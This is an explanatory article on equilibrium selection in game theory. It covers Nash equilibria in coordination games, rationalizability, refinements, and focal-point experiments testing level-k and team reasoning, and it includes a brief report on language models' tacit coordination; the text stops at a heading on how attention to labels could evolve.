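# Equilibrium selection: how players coordinate when a game has several equilibria

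## Why a game can have several equilibria

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's outcome depends on what others choose. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. John Nash introduced it in 1950. Many games have several Nash equilibria, and nobody can predict from the rules and payoffs alone which one people will reach, or whether they will reach any. Equilibrium selection is the part of game theory that tries to explain or predict which one they play.

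The problem arises wherever people want to match each other's choices, as when drivers choose a side of the road, firms choose a file format, or traders decide what to accept as money. Some theorists argue that players choose the option that stands out, while others focus on the size of the payoffs or the risk that other players will choose differently. Another approach assumes that players have small private doubts about the payoffs. Evolutionary models, to which the economist Larry Samuelson has contributed a great deal, assume that people do little reasoning and instead learn, imitate and occasionally make mistakes. Sometimes players can also talk before they choose.

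### The parts of a game

*Strategic Equilibrium* (Van Damme, 2002) defines a game by its players, each player's set of strategies, and each player's payoff function, which assigns a number to every combination of strategies. The players choose simultaneously and independently. Payoffs represent everything a player cares about in an outcome, and theorists scale them so that a player facing uncertainty prefers the option with the higher expected payoff (the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities).

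A strategy is a complete plan that specifies a move for every situation in which the player might have to act. Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, traces the idea to a remark by Émile Borel in 1921, which John von Neumann worked out fully in 1928. Players can choose their plans before play begins, so even a game with many turns reduces to one simultaneous choice of plans. A small payoff table can therefore represent a longer game than it appears to.

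A player's best response is the strategy that pays that player most, given what the player expects the others to do. In a Nash equilibrium every strategy is a best response to the rest. Write u_i for the payoff of player i, s_i for that player's strategy and s_−i for everyone else's. The condition is then

u_i(s_i, s_−i) ≥ u_i(s_i′, s_−i)

for every player i and every alternative strategy s_i′. Where the left side is always strictly larger, so that every player would lose by changing strategy alone, the equilibrium is strict.

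### Three small games

Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each chooses to keep left or right. In this table and those that follow, one player picks the row and the other picks the column, and the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The driving game has two strict equilibria, one in which both drivers keep left and one in which both keep right. A pure strategy is a definite choice, while a mixed strategy assigns probabilities to several choices. The game also has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies, in which each driver keeps left with probability 1/2. Left and right then give the other driver the same expected payoff, so neither driver can gain by changing, even though they crash half the time. This equilibrium cannot be strict, because a player who mixes is indifferent between the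 options in the mix and loses nothing by switching to one of them.

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, interpret the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium as each player's uncertainty about the other's choice. On this reading, each driver makes a definite choice rather than tossing a coin.

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. His theorem does not limit how many there can be. Unless the payoffs are exceptional, a game with k pure equilibria has at least 2k − 1 equilibria in total, a result that van Damme credits to Gul and colleagues. The total can be far higher than this minimum. If the drivers had ten options to match on instead of two, the game would have 1,023 equilibria, one for each set of options that both drivers might choose among with equal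 probability.

The road game is a coordination game, in which players do better by matching their choices, so several matched outcomes are equilibria. It is an easy one because its two good outcomes are equally good. The stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, is harder. Two hunters choose separately what to hunt. They can catch a stag only if both hunt it, but either can catch a hare alone.

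| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Hare** | 4, 0 | 4, 4 |

Suppose a hunter thinks the other will choose Stag with probability p. Choosing Stag then gives a payoff of 5 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 5p. Choosing Hare gives 4 whatever the other hunter does. Stag is the better choice only if 5p > 4, so p must be above 4/5. A hunter who is 75 per cent sure that the other will choose Stag should still choose Hare, because the expected payoff from Stag is only 3.75.

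The game therefore has two strict equilibria. If both hunters expect Stag (p = 1), each gets 5 and would get 4 by switching to Hare. If both expect Hare (p = 0), each gets 4 and would get 0 by switching to Stag. The mixed equilibrium is at the threshold, where each hunter chooses Stag with probability 4/5. They then catch a stag together 64 per cent of the time, only one of them hunts stag 32 per cent of the time, and both catch hares the remaining 4 per cent.

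This third equilibrium pays each hunter 4 on average, no more than a guaranteed hare. If a shared stag were worth 8 instead of 5, the threshold would fall to 1/2, and so would the probability of Stag in the mixed equilibrium, so a bigger prize would go with less stag hunting in that equilibrium. It is also fragile, since a belief slightly above 4/5 makes Stag the best response and a belief slightly below makes it Hare. It is a poor prediction of what two hunters will do, but it is important in models of learning because it separates the basins of attraction, the sets of starting points that lead to one equilibrium or the other. Against an opponent equally likely to choose either action, Hare pays 4 and Stag pays 2.5 on average, which makes both choosing Hare the risk-dominant equilibrium.

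In the third game, the players disagree about which equilibrium they want. It is traditionally called the battle of the sexes and described as a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. The payoffs here come from *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996).

| | Football | Concert |
|---|---|---|
| **Football** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Concert** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

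Meeting at either event is a strict equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, each player goes to their own favourite with probability 3/4. If the column player goes to the football with probability 1/4, the row player expects 3 × 1/4 = 3/4 from the football and 1 × 3/4 = 3/4 from the concert. The couple meet only three times in eight, and each expects 3/4, less than the 1 they would get by always meeting at the other's favourite. If they chose the event by tossing a coin that both could see, each would average 2, but they would first have to agree which event heads stands for.

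This kind of conflict seems to make coordination harder in practice as well as in theory. *Compromise or Alternation?* surveys earlier experiments and reports that even small differences in payoffs can weaken players' confidence that they will settle on the same equilibrium.

### What rationality rules out

Nash argued that we should expect players to reach an equilibrium. He reasoned that a rational prediction of play should be unique, that players should be able to work it out and use it, and that knowing it should give none of them a reason to depart from it. Any prediction that meets these conditions is a Nash equilibrium. As van Damme points out, the uniqueness condition is the problem. The argument seems to require a theory that selects one equilibrium in every game, but the definition of equilibrium allows three in the stag hunt.

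The players' rationality might determine which equilibrium they play. A player is rational in this sense if they maximise expected payoff given some belief about the other player. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out which strategies are possible when both players are rational and their rationality and the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. They called these strategies rationalizable.

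To find the rationalizable strategies, we first delete every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about what the other players will do. A player who knows that the others are rational gives their deleted strategies probability zero. After that, more strategies may no longer be a best response to any remaining belief. We delete those too, and repeat until there are none left to delete.

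Adding two options, Home and Visit, to the stag hunt shows how the procedure works. Home yields 1 whatever the other hunter does. Visit yields 6 if the other hunter chooses Home and 0 otherwise. The procedure eliminates Home in the first round because Hare always yields more. Visit survives that round because it is the best response to Home. But once each hunter knows that the other will not choose Home, each can expect 0 from Visit, so the procedure eliminates it in the second round. It then stops, leaving Stag and Hare.

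Common knowledge of rationality doesn't settle the choice between Stag and Hare, because an endless chain of reasons supports each. I hunt stag because I expect you to hunt stag, and I expect that because I think you expect it of me, and so on. The same reasoning supports Hare. Bernheim showed that every strategy belonging to a Nash equilibrium is rationalizable, so common knowledge of rationality rules out no strategies in any of the three example games.

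Common knowledge of rationality does not even guarantee that the players end up in an equilibrium. One hunter can follow the first chain of reasoning while the other follows the second, in which case one of them gets nothing. Bernheim also describes how, in a game with three players, one player may think that the other two anticipate different equilibria, and may respond with a strategy that belongs to neither.

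So expecting players to reach an equilibrium means assuming something about their beliefs that doesn't follow from their rationality. Bernheim considers this a psychological assumption, which may be plausible in some games but not others.

### What players have to believe

Aumann and Brandenburger asked how much players must know for equilibrium to follow. They started from the nearly trivial observation that if each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, the choices form a Nash equilibrium, since each is a best response to the rest. This result doesn't require common knowledge, and the players don't even have to know that the others are rational. The difficulty in a simultaneous game is that players must know what the others will choose without first seeing them choose.

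The main result for two players assumes that they know each other's conjectures rather than each other's choices. A conjecture is the set of probabilities that one player assigns to the other's options. If each player knows both payoff functions, the other's conjecture, and that the other is rational, then the pair of conjectures is a Nash equilibrium. Any option of Rowena's to which Colin assigns positive probability must be a best response to her conjecture about him, because he knows her payoffs, her conjecture, and that she is rational. The same argument applies to the options of his to which she assigns positive probability.

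In the stag hunt, suppose Rowena thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Colin will choose Stag, while Colin thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she will. She hunts stag because her expected payoff is 4.5, compared with 4 from hare. He hunts hare because stag would give him an expected payoff of only 1.5. Both are rational, but they miscoordinate. If Colin learned her conjecture, he would know that she was going to hunt stag and could no longer believe 30 per cent. Mutual knowledge of this kind leaves only three possible pairs of beliefs: both players are certain the other will choose Stag, both are certain the other will choose Hare, or both give Stag a probability of exactly 4/5. These are the three equilibria, and the theorem does not determine which pair the players hold.

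In an example from the same paper, Rowena and Colin earn 2 each if both choose the first option, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. Aumann and Brandenburger describe a case where each is sure the other will choose the second option. Both players are rational and each knows what the other will do, yet they end up in the equilibrium that pays half as much as the other.

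With three or more players, the theorem needs stronger conditions because two players may hold different conjectures about a third, leaving no single candidate for that player's mixed strategy. It adds a common prior, meaning that players' probabilities differ only because their information differs, and requires the conjectures to be common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger used counterexamples to show that weaker versions of these conditions do not guarantee equilibrium. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by chance while knowing very little.

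To illustrate how one player might know another's conjecture, Aumann and Brandenburger describe a car buyer who has seen the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, though they say they do not want to make too much of the story. Still, it seems reasonable that such knowledge might come from a record of past behaviour that both sides have seen, which two strangers playing once would not have.

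### What refinements remove

Game theorists also hoped that some equilibria were defective and that a better definition of equilibrium would exclude them. Starting with Reinhard Selten's work in 1965, and especially in the 1980s, they produced a long series of such definitions, known as refinements.

Some Nash equilibria rest on an implausible threat. In an example from Hillas and Kohlberg, Player 1 can end the game at once, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 2 and Player 2 a payoff of 5, or let Player 2 move. Player 2 then chooses between an outcome that gives Player 1 4 and Player 2 1, and one that gives both 0. In one Nash equilibrium, Player 1 ends the game at once because Player 2 would otherwise choose 0 for both. Player 1 is responding correctly to the threat, and Player 2 never has to carry it out. But Player 2 would get 0 instead of 1 by carrying it out, so Player 1 has no good reason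 to believe it. Requiring sensible choices at every point in the game, including points the players do not expect to reach, eliminates this equilibrium.

The other target was any equilibrium in which a player uses a weakly dominated strategy. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one. In Samuelson's joint-venture game, a very simple example, two potential partners each choose In or Out.

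| | In | Out |
|---|---|---|
| **In** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both partners choosing In is a strict equilibrium. Both choosing Out is also a Nash equilibrium, since a partner who switches to In alone still gets nothing. But Out is weakly dominated, because In never does worse and does better if the other partner joins. *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, by Govindan and Wilson, describes one family of refinements that tests an equilibrium by looking at nearby games in which every contingency has some positive probability. If each partner chooses In by accident one time in a hundred, In has an expected payoff of at least 0.02 while Out still gives 0, so both choosing Out is no longer an equilibrium and the venture goes ahead.

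If one cell of the payoff table changes so that each partner earns 1 when both stay out, perhaps from another project that also takes two, both choosing Out becomes a strict equilibrium. Against a partner who chooses In by accident one time in a hundred, a player expects 0.99 from Out and 0.02 from In. The equilibrium therefore survives the test that eliminated it before the change.

The same is true of the stag hunt. When both hunt hares, a one per cent chance that the other hunter will go for the stag raises the expected payoff of Stag from 0 to 0.05, still below the 4 from Hare. In any strict equilibrium, each player would lose by deviating, and a small enough chance of mistakes changes expected payoffs too little to offset that loss. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Refinements and Higher Order Beliefs*, describe strict equilibria as surviving all the usual refinements, but add that some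 do not survive a small lack of common knowledge about the payoffs.

Deleting weakly dominated strategies round after round does not help either. Dekel and Fudenberg found that once players have any doubt about their opponents' payoffs, rationality justifies only one round of such deletions, followed by repeated deletion of strategies that are strictly worse than some alternative. That one round removes Out from the original joint venture, but it removes nothing from the road game, the stag hunt or the battle of the sexes.

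Hillas and Kohlberg distinguish refinement from selection with a game that pays each player 10 if both choose one option, 1 if both choose the other, and nothing if their choices differ. They concede that the equilibrium paying 1 is unintuitive but maintain that it is perfectly self-enforcing, because a player who expects the other to choose the lower-paying option should choose it as well. On their account, refinement means looking for what is wrong with a particular equilibrium, whereas the difficulty here is that there are two equilibria with nothing wrong with either.

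*Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games*, an experimental paper, describes two software companies that must each choose between two standards, one of which is twice as good for both companies as the other. Orthodox theory gives neither company a reason to choose the better standard, and the paper treats this as a well-known shortcoming of the theory. The criticism seems fair, since almost anyone would know to choose the better standard. But they would know this because they expect others to see the matter as they do, and that expectation is not part of the payoff table or the assumption of rationality.

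### Samuelson's two questions

In a 2002 article on evolution and game theory, Samuelson reduced the matter to whether we should expect equilibrium play and, if so, which equilibrium to expect.

How players come to expect the same equilibrium and which equilibrium they settle on are separate questions, and answering one need not help answer the other. A theory might explain why drivers in any country end up on the same side of the road without predicting whether it will be the left. Conversely, the better software standard may seem the obvious choice even to someone who has no general account of how players' beliefs come to agree. The second question has been hard to answer. Samuelson (2016), in *Game Theory in Economics and Beyond*, still listed multiple equilibria among the key challenges for the field.

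Bernheim doubted that repetition could answer the first question for fully rational players. If they know that they will play again, the repeated game is a new, larger game with its own multiplicity problem. He also noted that an adjustment process is easy to construct once theorists stop assuming perfect rationality. In evolutionary game theory, players respond to what others have been doing rather than deducing what they will do, and the theorist works out where that leads.

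Writers on such processes often use Adam Smith's phrase "the invisible hand", which covers two claims. One is that order arises from separate choices without anyone designing it, and the other is that this order is good for the people involved. The stag hunt shows that the first can be true when the second is false. If all the hunters in a population come to hunt hares, each responding sensibly to the rest, they produce an order that nobody planned, but each earns 4 when 5 was possible.

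## Focal points: choosing what stands out

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people to imagine that they had to meet someone in New York City. The two had not agreed on a place or time and could not contact each other. More than half chose Grand Central Station, usually the information booth, and nearly all chose noon.

Schelling also asked people to call heads or tails, with a prize only if a partner called the same side, and 36 out of 42 called heads. In another problem, two people each wrote down a claim to part of $100 and got what they had claimed only if the claims added up to $100 or less. Out of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. These were informal surveys of small groups, but the answers agree far too often to be random guesses.

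Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option players converge on because it stands out to them and they expect it to stand out to others. Each person looks for a clue to "what the other expects him to be expected to do". Grand Central was no better a place to meet than a library or a bar, but Schelling's respondents came from New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central, so each could easily expect the other to think of it. People from somewhere else might have chosen a different place or missed each other.

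An option can also stand out because people chose it last time, because someone has announced it, or because it gives everyone a higher payoff than the alternatives. In the New York question, the players have only the names of the places and what they know about them, so none of these reasons applies.

### Why a payoff table cannot contain the answer

Suppose that Grand Central and the public library are the only two candidates. The meeting problem then has the same payoff table as the driving game, with 1 for each player if they match and 0 if they don't. Swapping the labels A and B on the two places leaves the table unchanged. A rule that uses only payoffs therefore cannot select A over B, because after the swap it would have to select the other place. The only equilibrium that gives the two places equal probability is the mixed one, in which the players miss each other half the time.

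Two people choosing places at random are less likely to meet when there are more places to choose from. With 100 places, there are 10,000 possible pairs of choices, and both people choose the same place in only 100 of them, so they would meet one time in 100.

The theorist discarded useful information by replacing the names with A and B. Giving Grand Central a higher payoff would not correctly restore that information, because neither person cares where they meet, and either would go to the library if they knew the other was there. The players need a shared description of the options, and the standard payoff table has no place for one.

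In game theory, a label is a feature of an option that doesn't affect payoffs, such as its name, colour or position. In a pure coordination game, every match gives the same payoff, so if people match more often than they would by chance, the labels must be the reason.

### Picking freely and trying to match

Schelling had no comparison group, so his respondents might just have been giving the first answer that came to mind. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested this by putting the same open questions to two groups. People in one group could answer however they liked. Each person in the other group had an anonymous partner in the room and tried to give the same answer as that partner. Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, reports the most common answers to four of the questions, in per cent:

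| Question | Answering freely | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Any flower | rose 35.2, daffodil 13.6, daisy 10.2 | rose 66.7, daisy 13.3, daffodil 6.7 |
| Any year | 1971 8.0, 1990 6.8, 2000 6.8 | 1990 61.1, 2000 11.1, 1969 5.6 |
| Any colour | blue 38.6, red 33.0, green 12.5 | red 58.9, blue 27.8 |
| Any positive number | 7 11.4, 2 10.2, 10 5.7 | 1 40.0, 7 14.4, 10 13.3 |

The two columns differ, so people did not match only because similar things come to everyone's mind. The rose was already the most common flower and became more so when people had a partner to match. On the other questions, the most common answer changed. Hardly anyone wrote 1 when free to write any number, but two in five did when they had a partner. People answering freely chose a wide range of years, perhaps because many picked a birthday or another personal date. Those with a partner converged on 1990, presumably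 the current year.

Geurts uses these results to distinguish two kinds of salience. An option has subjective salience if it stands out to an individual, and common salience if it stands out to the players as a group. The number 1, for example, has common salience but little subjective salience. People may not notice what is special about it until they need something to agree on.

### The coordination index

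Researchers measure success in these games with the coordination index, the chance that two randomly drawn players gave the same answer. If n people answer and m_j of them choose option j, the index is

c = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

where the sum runs over all the options. Suppose ten people each name a flower, and six say rose, three say daisy and one says tulip. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw one person and then another. In 6 × 5 = 30 of them both said rose, and in 3 × 2 = 6 both said daisy. The person who said tulip has nobody to match. The index is therefore 36/90, or 0.4.

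That number is hard to interpret unless we know how many options there were, because people choosing at random match more often when the list is short. Some studies therefore multiply the index by the number of options, so that random choice gives a value of about 1. If rose, daisy and tulip were the only flowers available, the normalised index would be 1.2, slightly better than chance.

For a large group, squaring the share of each answer and adding the squares gives nearly the same result as the formula. By this method, the answers that Geurts lists for Mehta and colleagues give a roughly 16 per cent chance of a match on flowers when people answered freely and 47 per cent when they tried to match. The chance rose from 27 to 42 per cent for colours, from 3 to 21 per cent for numbers, and from 2 to 39 per cent for years. These figures are slightly too low because they leave out the rarer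 answers. People who tried to match did so much more often than they would have by choosing at random, but two strangers would still have failed more often than not on all four questions.

In *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options*, Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017) tested whether players coordinate better when they choose from a short list. They asked 100 students at the University of East Anglia to try to match a partner's answer in 16 categories, such as fruits, sports and metals. In half the categories, students could give any answer, and in the other half they had to choose from the five most popular answers from a pilot study.

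The short lists mostly did not help. The index was significantly higher with the open question in six categories, although four of those differences were significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. It was significantly higher with the list only for metals. For sports, it was 0.85 with the open question and 0.65 with the list.

The lists also changed what people chose. Students free to name any city most often said London. Given the options Norwich, London, New York, Tokyo and Birmingham, they most often chose Norwich, the city they were in. When asked for a number, they most often said 1 if the question was open and 10 if the options were 10, 1, 7, 5 and 2.

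In a second experiment, Hargreaves Heap and colleagues asked people to apply seven rules, such as choosing their favourite, the best known or the odd one out, to the same categories. If everyone had stuck to any one of these rules, they would have matched more often with the short lists than with open questions. The best-fitting explanation is that people use different rules when they see a list, though this accounts for only a small part of the advantage of open questions. What stands out seems to depend on which rule people apply, and they have to coordinate on the rule too.

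### Why expect the other player to follow the label?

Salience alone doesn't give a rational player a reason to choose an option. Geurts sets out the argument for this, which comes from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. Suppose that an option stands out to both players and that this is common knowledge between them. Each player still has no reason to choose it unless they expect the other to choose it, and the other is in the same position. This is the same endless chain of reasons that supports both Stag and Hare in the stag hunt.

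Geurts replies that Gilbert's standard of rationality is too strict, because people's reasoning is limited and it is sensible for them to take each other's limits into account. That seems right, but it doesn't explain how people do reason. There are three main proposals.

#### Level-k reasoning

Level-k reasoning ends the chain by assuming that it starts with someone who isn't thinking about the other player at all. It goes as follows:

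- A level-0 player picks whatever appeals to them.
- A level-1 player assumes that the partner is at level 0 and chooses what they think the partner is most likely to pick.
- A level-2 player assumes that the partner is at level 1 and chooses what such a partner would choose, and so on.

Cognitive hierarchy theory is similar to level-k theory, but its players expect a mixture of people at the levels below their own. Both theories can apply even if there are few or no level-0 players, as long as other players think there might be some.

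In a pure coordination game, players at higher levels mostly repeat the level-1 choice. If I think you would pick a rose, I say rose, and someone who expects me to do so says rose as well. A mild preference among people who aren't thinking strategically can therefore become strong agreement among strategic players, as happened with flowers.

The theory has more trouble with colours. Blue was the most common free choice, at 38.6 per cent, against 33.0 per cent for red. A level-1 player who knew this would say blue, but most people trying to match said red. Level-k reasoning can account for this if people wrongly believed that red was more popular, and they could easily have made that mistake when the gap was so small. The same explanation is less plausible for numbers, because so many people would have had to think that 1 was the number a stranger would pick unprompted, when fewer than one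 in twenty did.

#### Team reasoning

In team reasoning, developed by Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach, a player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what you will do?" The player looks for a rule that would give the best result if both players followed it, then does their own part. Because the player doesn't begin by predicting the partner's choice, the chain of expectations never starts.

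Suppose two players are trying to choose the same city from Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon, Madrid and Mannheim. "Choose your favourite" is a poor rule because their favourites may differ, whereas "choose the city that isn't a capital" leads both to Mannheim if they follow it. Few people would pick Mannheim for its own sake, and a level-1 player who knows this would avoid it. But if both players ask what they should do together, Mannheim is an excellent choice because it is the odd one out.

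The same reasoning suggests why people write down 1 when they can choose any positive number. It is the smallest positive whole number, and there is no largest one that would also stand out.

Team reasoning departs from the usual assumption that each player chooses a best response, so it needs an explanation of when people start to think as a team. It can also fail if only one player does it, since someone who goes to Mannheim while their partner goes to Berlin gets nothing. When several rules look equally good, the team has to coordinate on a rule before it can coordinate on an option.

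#### Variable frames

Bacharach also tried to put the labels into the game itself. In his variable frame theory, a frame is the set of descriptions a player has in mind, and a player can choose only among actions they can describe in those terms. Someone looking at three identical red blocks can decide only to "take a red one", so they have a one in three chance of picking the same block as a partner who decides the same.

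Suppose two players each try to pick the same block from a set of ten, three red and seven yellow, and one of the yellow blocks has an unusual grain. Everyone notices the colours, but each player notices the grain with probability v. If both take a red block at random, they match one time in three. If everyone who notices the grain takes the odd block, a player who has noticed it matches with probability v, the chance that the partner has noticed it too. That player does better with the odd block if v is greater than 1/3. If only one person in five would notice the grain, a red block is the better choice.

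A good focal point must therefore be both rare and easy to notice, and these requirements can conflict. The theory makes this trade-off precise, which improves on saying only that people choose what stands out. But someone still has to supply the probabilities of noticing. The theory also needs a reason for players to choose the better of two plans when each would be an equilibrium, which team reasoning could provide.

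### Amsterdam and Nottingham

In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) tested cognitive hierarchy theory against team reasoning in two experiments, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham. They asked 14 questions at each site and used three sets of instructions. Under "pick", participants simply chose an option. Under "guess", they guessed what another participant had picked, and under "coordinate", they tried to choose the same option as a partner.

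Comparing guessing with coordinating separates the theories. A level-1 player trying to coordinate does exactly what a guesser does, so cognitive hierarchy theory predicts similar answers in the two tasks. Team reasoners may instead coordinate on an option that few people would pick and few would guess.

In Amsterdam, one question offered Mannheim and four capitals. Only 17 per cent guessed Mannheim, but 44 per cent chose it when trying to coordinate, as team reasoning predicts. A question in Nottingham offered Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. Calais was likewise the only option that wasn't a capital, but Paris drew 51 per cent of guesses and 61 per cent of attempts to coordinate. Overall, the Amsterdam results strongly supported team reasoning, while the Nottingham results supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

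Bardsley and colleagues also gave participants questionnaires, and concluded that how people reason depends on the context of the decision. At each site, a large majority seemed to have found the same way of looking for a focal point. Bardsley and colleagues took this as evidence that people can somehow recognise which kind of reasoning a situation calls for, an ability that neither theory describes.

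The Paris question suggests how this could work. If half the people around you would guess Paris, choosing Calais because it is the odd one out makes sense only if you are confident that your partner will too. So choosing Paris isn't irrational, even for someone who has noticed the alternative. But the two experiments had different participants and asked different questions, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the cities listed and how much from the participants.

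*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions to more than 20 language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. When trying to coordinate, the models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did worse on the Nottingham ones, which depended more on cultural knowledge. Longer reasoning did not help, but telling the models to choose the most culturally relevant option closed the gap.

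### Famous options get in the way

Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, are more skeptical of people's skill at using focal points. They gave students in San Diego sets of three options, two American presidents and one Chinese city, and offered $5 for choosing the same option as a partner. Before choosing, the students shuffled cards with the names on them so that nobody could coordinate on the first option listed.

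The city is always the odd one out, but Gneezy and Rottenstreich varied how famous the options were. Other students guessed what someone had picked, or tried to match by choosing whichever option was "different". The table gives the percentage of students who chose the city in each task.

| Options | Guess | Coordinate | Find the different one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 46 | 64 | 87 |
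| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 51 | 38 | 92 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 16 | 22 | 80 |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 76 | 74 | 94 |

When the options were two obscure presidents and Tianjin, a less famous city, most students coordinated on Tianjin, and they chose it more often when coordinating than when guessing. This looks like team reasoning. When the options were Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, their choices were spread almost evenly, so two students drawn at random would have matched about one time in three, no better than chance. Yet when the instructions told them to look for the different option, 92 per cent identified Shanghai, which would have produced a match almost nine times in ten.

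So the students could see the odd one out, but the famous names seem to have led them to think about which option others would like. The last row doesn't distinguish between the theories, since Shanghai is both the most famous option and the odd one out.

These results don't contradict the Amsterdam experiment, where 44 per cent was well above 17 per cent but still a minority. Gneezy and Rottenstreich argue that the share choosing Mannheim might have been much higher if the other four cities had been obscure. Their comparison is cleaner than one between two countries because the students and the procedure stayed the same while the names changed.

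### Team reasoning when payoffs differ

Another way to compare the theories is to make the payoffs differ between equilibria. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) uses games with three equilibria, two of which are mirror images. For example, matching on A might pay the players 11 and 10, matching on B 10 and 11, and matching on C 9 each. Only the payoffs distinguish the options.

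Both players would rather match on A or B than on C. But as a pair they have no way to choose between A and B, so if they try for either they will match half the time at best, for an average of 5.25 each. If they both choose C, each gets 9 for certain. Under team reasoning, both should therefore choose C.

Level-k reasoning can keep players from coordinating in this game. If level-0 players are equally likely to choose any option, a level-1 player chooses the option that pays them 11 when both players choose it, which is A for one player and B for the other. Two level-1 players therefore fail to match. A level-2 player expects this and chooses the other player's preferred option, so two level-2 players also fail to match.

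Faillo and colleagues found that people are more likely to reason as a team if the option that is best for the pair also gives more equal payoffs than the others. They are less likely to do so if both players would earn more from either of the other matches. Option C in the example has both features, so the two effects oppose each other. People apparently find it hard to settle for 9 when they can see two ways for both players to do better, even if they have no way to agree on one.

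Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, considered another rival explanation, in which players assume their partner is equally likely to choose any option and respond to that. Team reasoning was the most common behaviour in their experiment, though it left some of the variation unexplained. The evidence since 2010 does not clearly favour either theory. Many people reason as a team in games like these, but whether they do depends on details that neither theory fully specifies.

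### When the players want different matches

In the labeled games so far, the players had no reason to disagree about which match was best. Schelling thought labels would also help players coordinate when they preferred different matches. He changed the coin problem so that if both players called heads, player A got $3 and player B got $2, while if both called tails, A got $2 and B got $3. This game has the same structure as the battle of the sexes. Among his respondents, 16 of the 22 in A's position called heads, as did 15 of the 22 in B's position, even though matching on tails would have paid B more.

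An A and a B drawn at random from these groups would match about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in the mixed equilibrium. Schelling's explanation was that "beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal", because the need to agree outweighs the disagreement.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* that focal points can work much less well when players prefer different outcomes. One of their games asked people to imagine playing with a University of Chicago student, with each player choosing between the Sears Tower, then the city's most famous building, and a much less famous skyscraper. With equal payoffs, about nine in ten chose the Sears Tower. Its fame was much less effective at coordinating choices when each building paid a different player slightly more.

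Crawford and colleagues also ran a laboratory version in which players chose between X and Y. When matching on either one paid both players $5, about three quarters chose X, giving a 64 per cent chance of a match. They then changed the payoffs so that matching on X paid the first player $5 and the second $5.10, and matching on Y did the reverse. The chance of a match fell to 38 per cent, lower than if everyone had tossed a coin. The ten-cent difference caused this drop even though failing to match cost each player at least $5.

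Players failed to coordinate for opposite reasons depending on the size of the payoff difference. With the ten-cent difference, most players chose the option that was better for their partner, so partners often chose different options. When the larger payoff was $6 instead of $5.10, they often failed to match because most chose the option that was better for themselves.

Level-k reasoning can explain this reversal. Suppose that a level-1 player thinks there is a 53 per cent chance that the partner will choose the partner's own favourite. With payoffs of $5 and $5.10, the expected payoff is 0.53 × 5 = $2.65 from giving way and 0.47 × 5.10 = $2.40 from holding out, so the player gives way. If the larger payoff is $6, the expected payoff from holding out rises to 0.47 × 6 = $2.82, so the player holds out. Since the partner makes the same calculation, two level-1 players never match in either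 game. The explanation works only if the assumed chance is between about 50.5 and 54.5 per cent, a small bias towards one's own favourite, so it seems somewhat sensitive to that assumption.

Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that when payoffs were asymmetric, the size of the stakes did not affect how often players matched. Players matched about as often as both the mixed equilibrium and the level-k model of Crawford and colleagues predict. Parravano and Poulsen suggest that whether people reason as a team depends on whether the payoffs are symmetric.

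Labels had more influence in later experiments on bargaining. *Focal Points in Tacit Bargaining Problems* (Andrea Isoni, Anders Poulsen, Robert Sugden and Kei Tsutsui, 2013) used a game called the bargaining table. A screen shows two players on opposite sides of a table, with discs of different values between them. Each player separately claims some of the discs, and they get what they claimed only if they claimed no disc in common.

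If one disc worth 5 is near you and another worth 6 is near your partner, you would both prefer the 6, but each taking the nearer disc is an obvious way to avoid a clash. Isoni and co-authors found that nearness helped players coordinate even when taking the nearer disc gave them unequal amounts, although conflicts of interest made the cue less effective.

One possible reason for the difference is that nearness suggests who should get what. The Sears Tower's fame gives two people a place to meet but has nothing to do with which of them should earn the extra dollar. A disc on a player's side of the table seems to belong to that player, so someone who settles for the smaller disc may feel that they are following a rule about property rather than giving in. If this is right, the Chicago result applies mainly to labels with no connection to how the gains are divided. That would matter outside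 the laboratory, where the parties to a dispute can often appeal to a boundary, a queue or prior possession.

### How attention to labels could evolve

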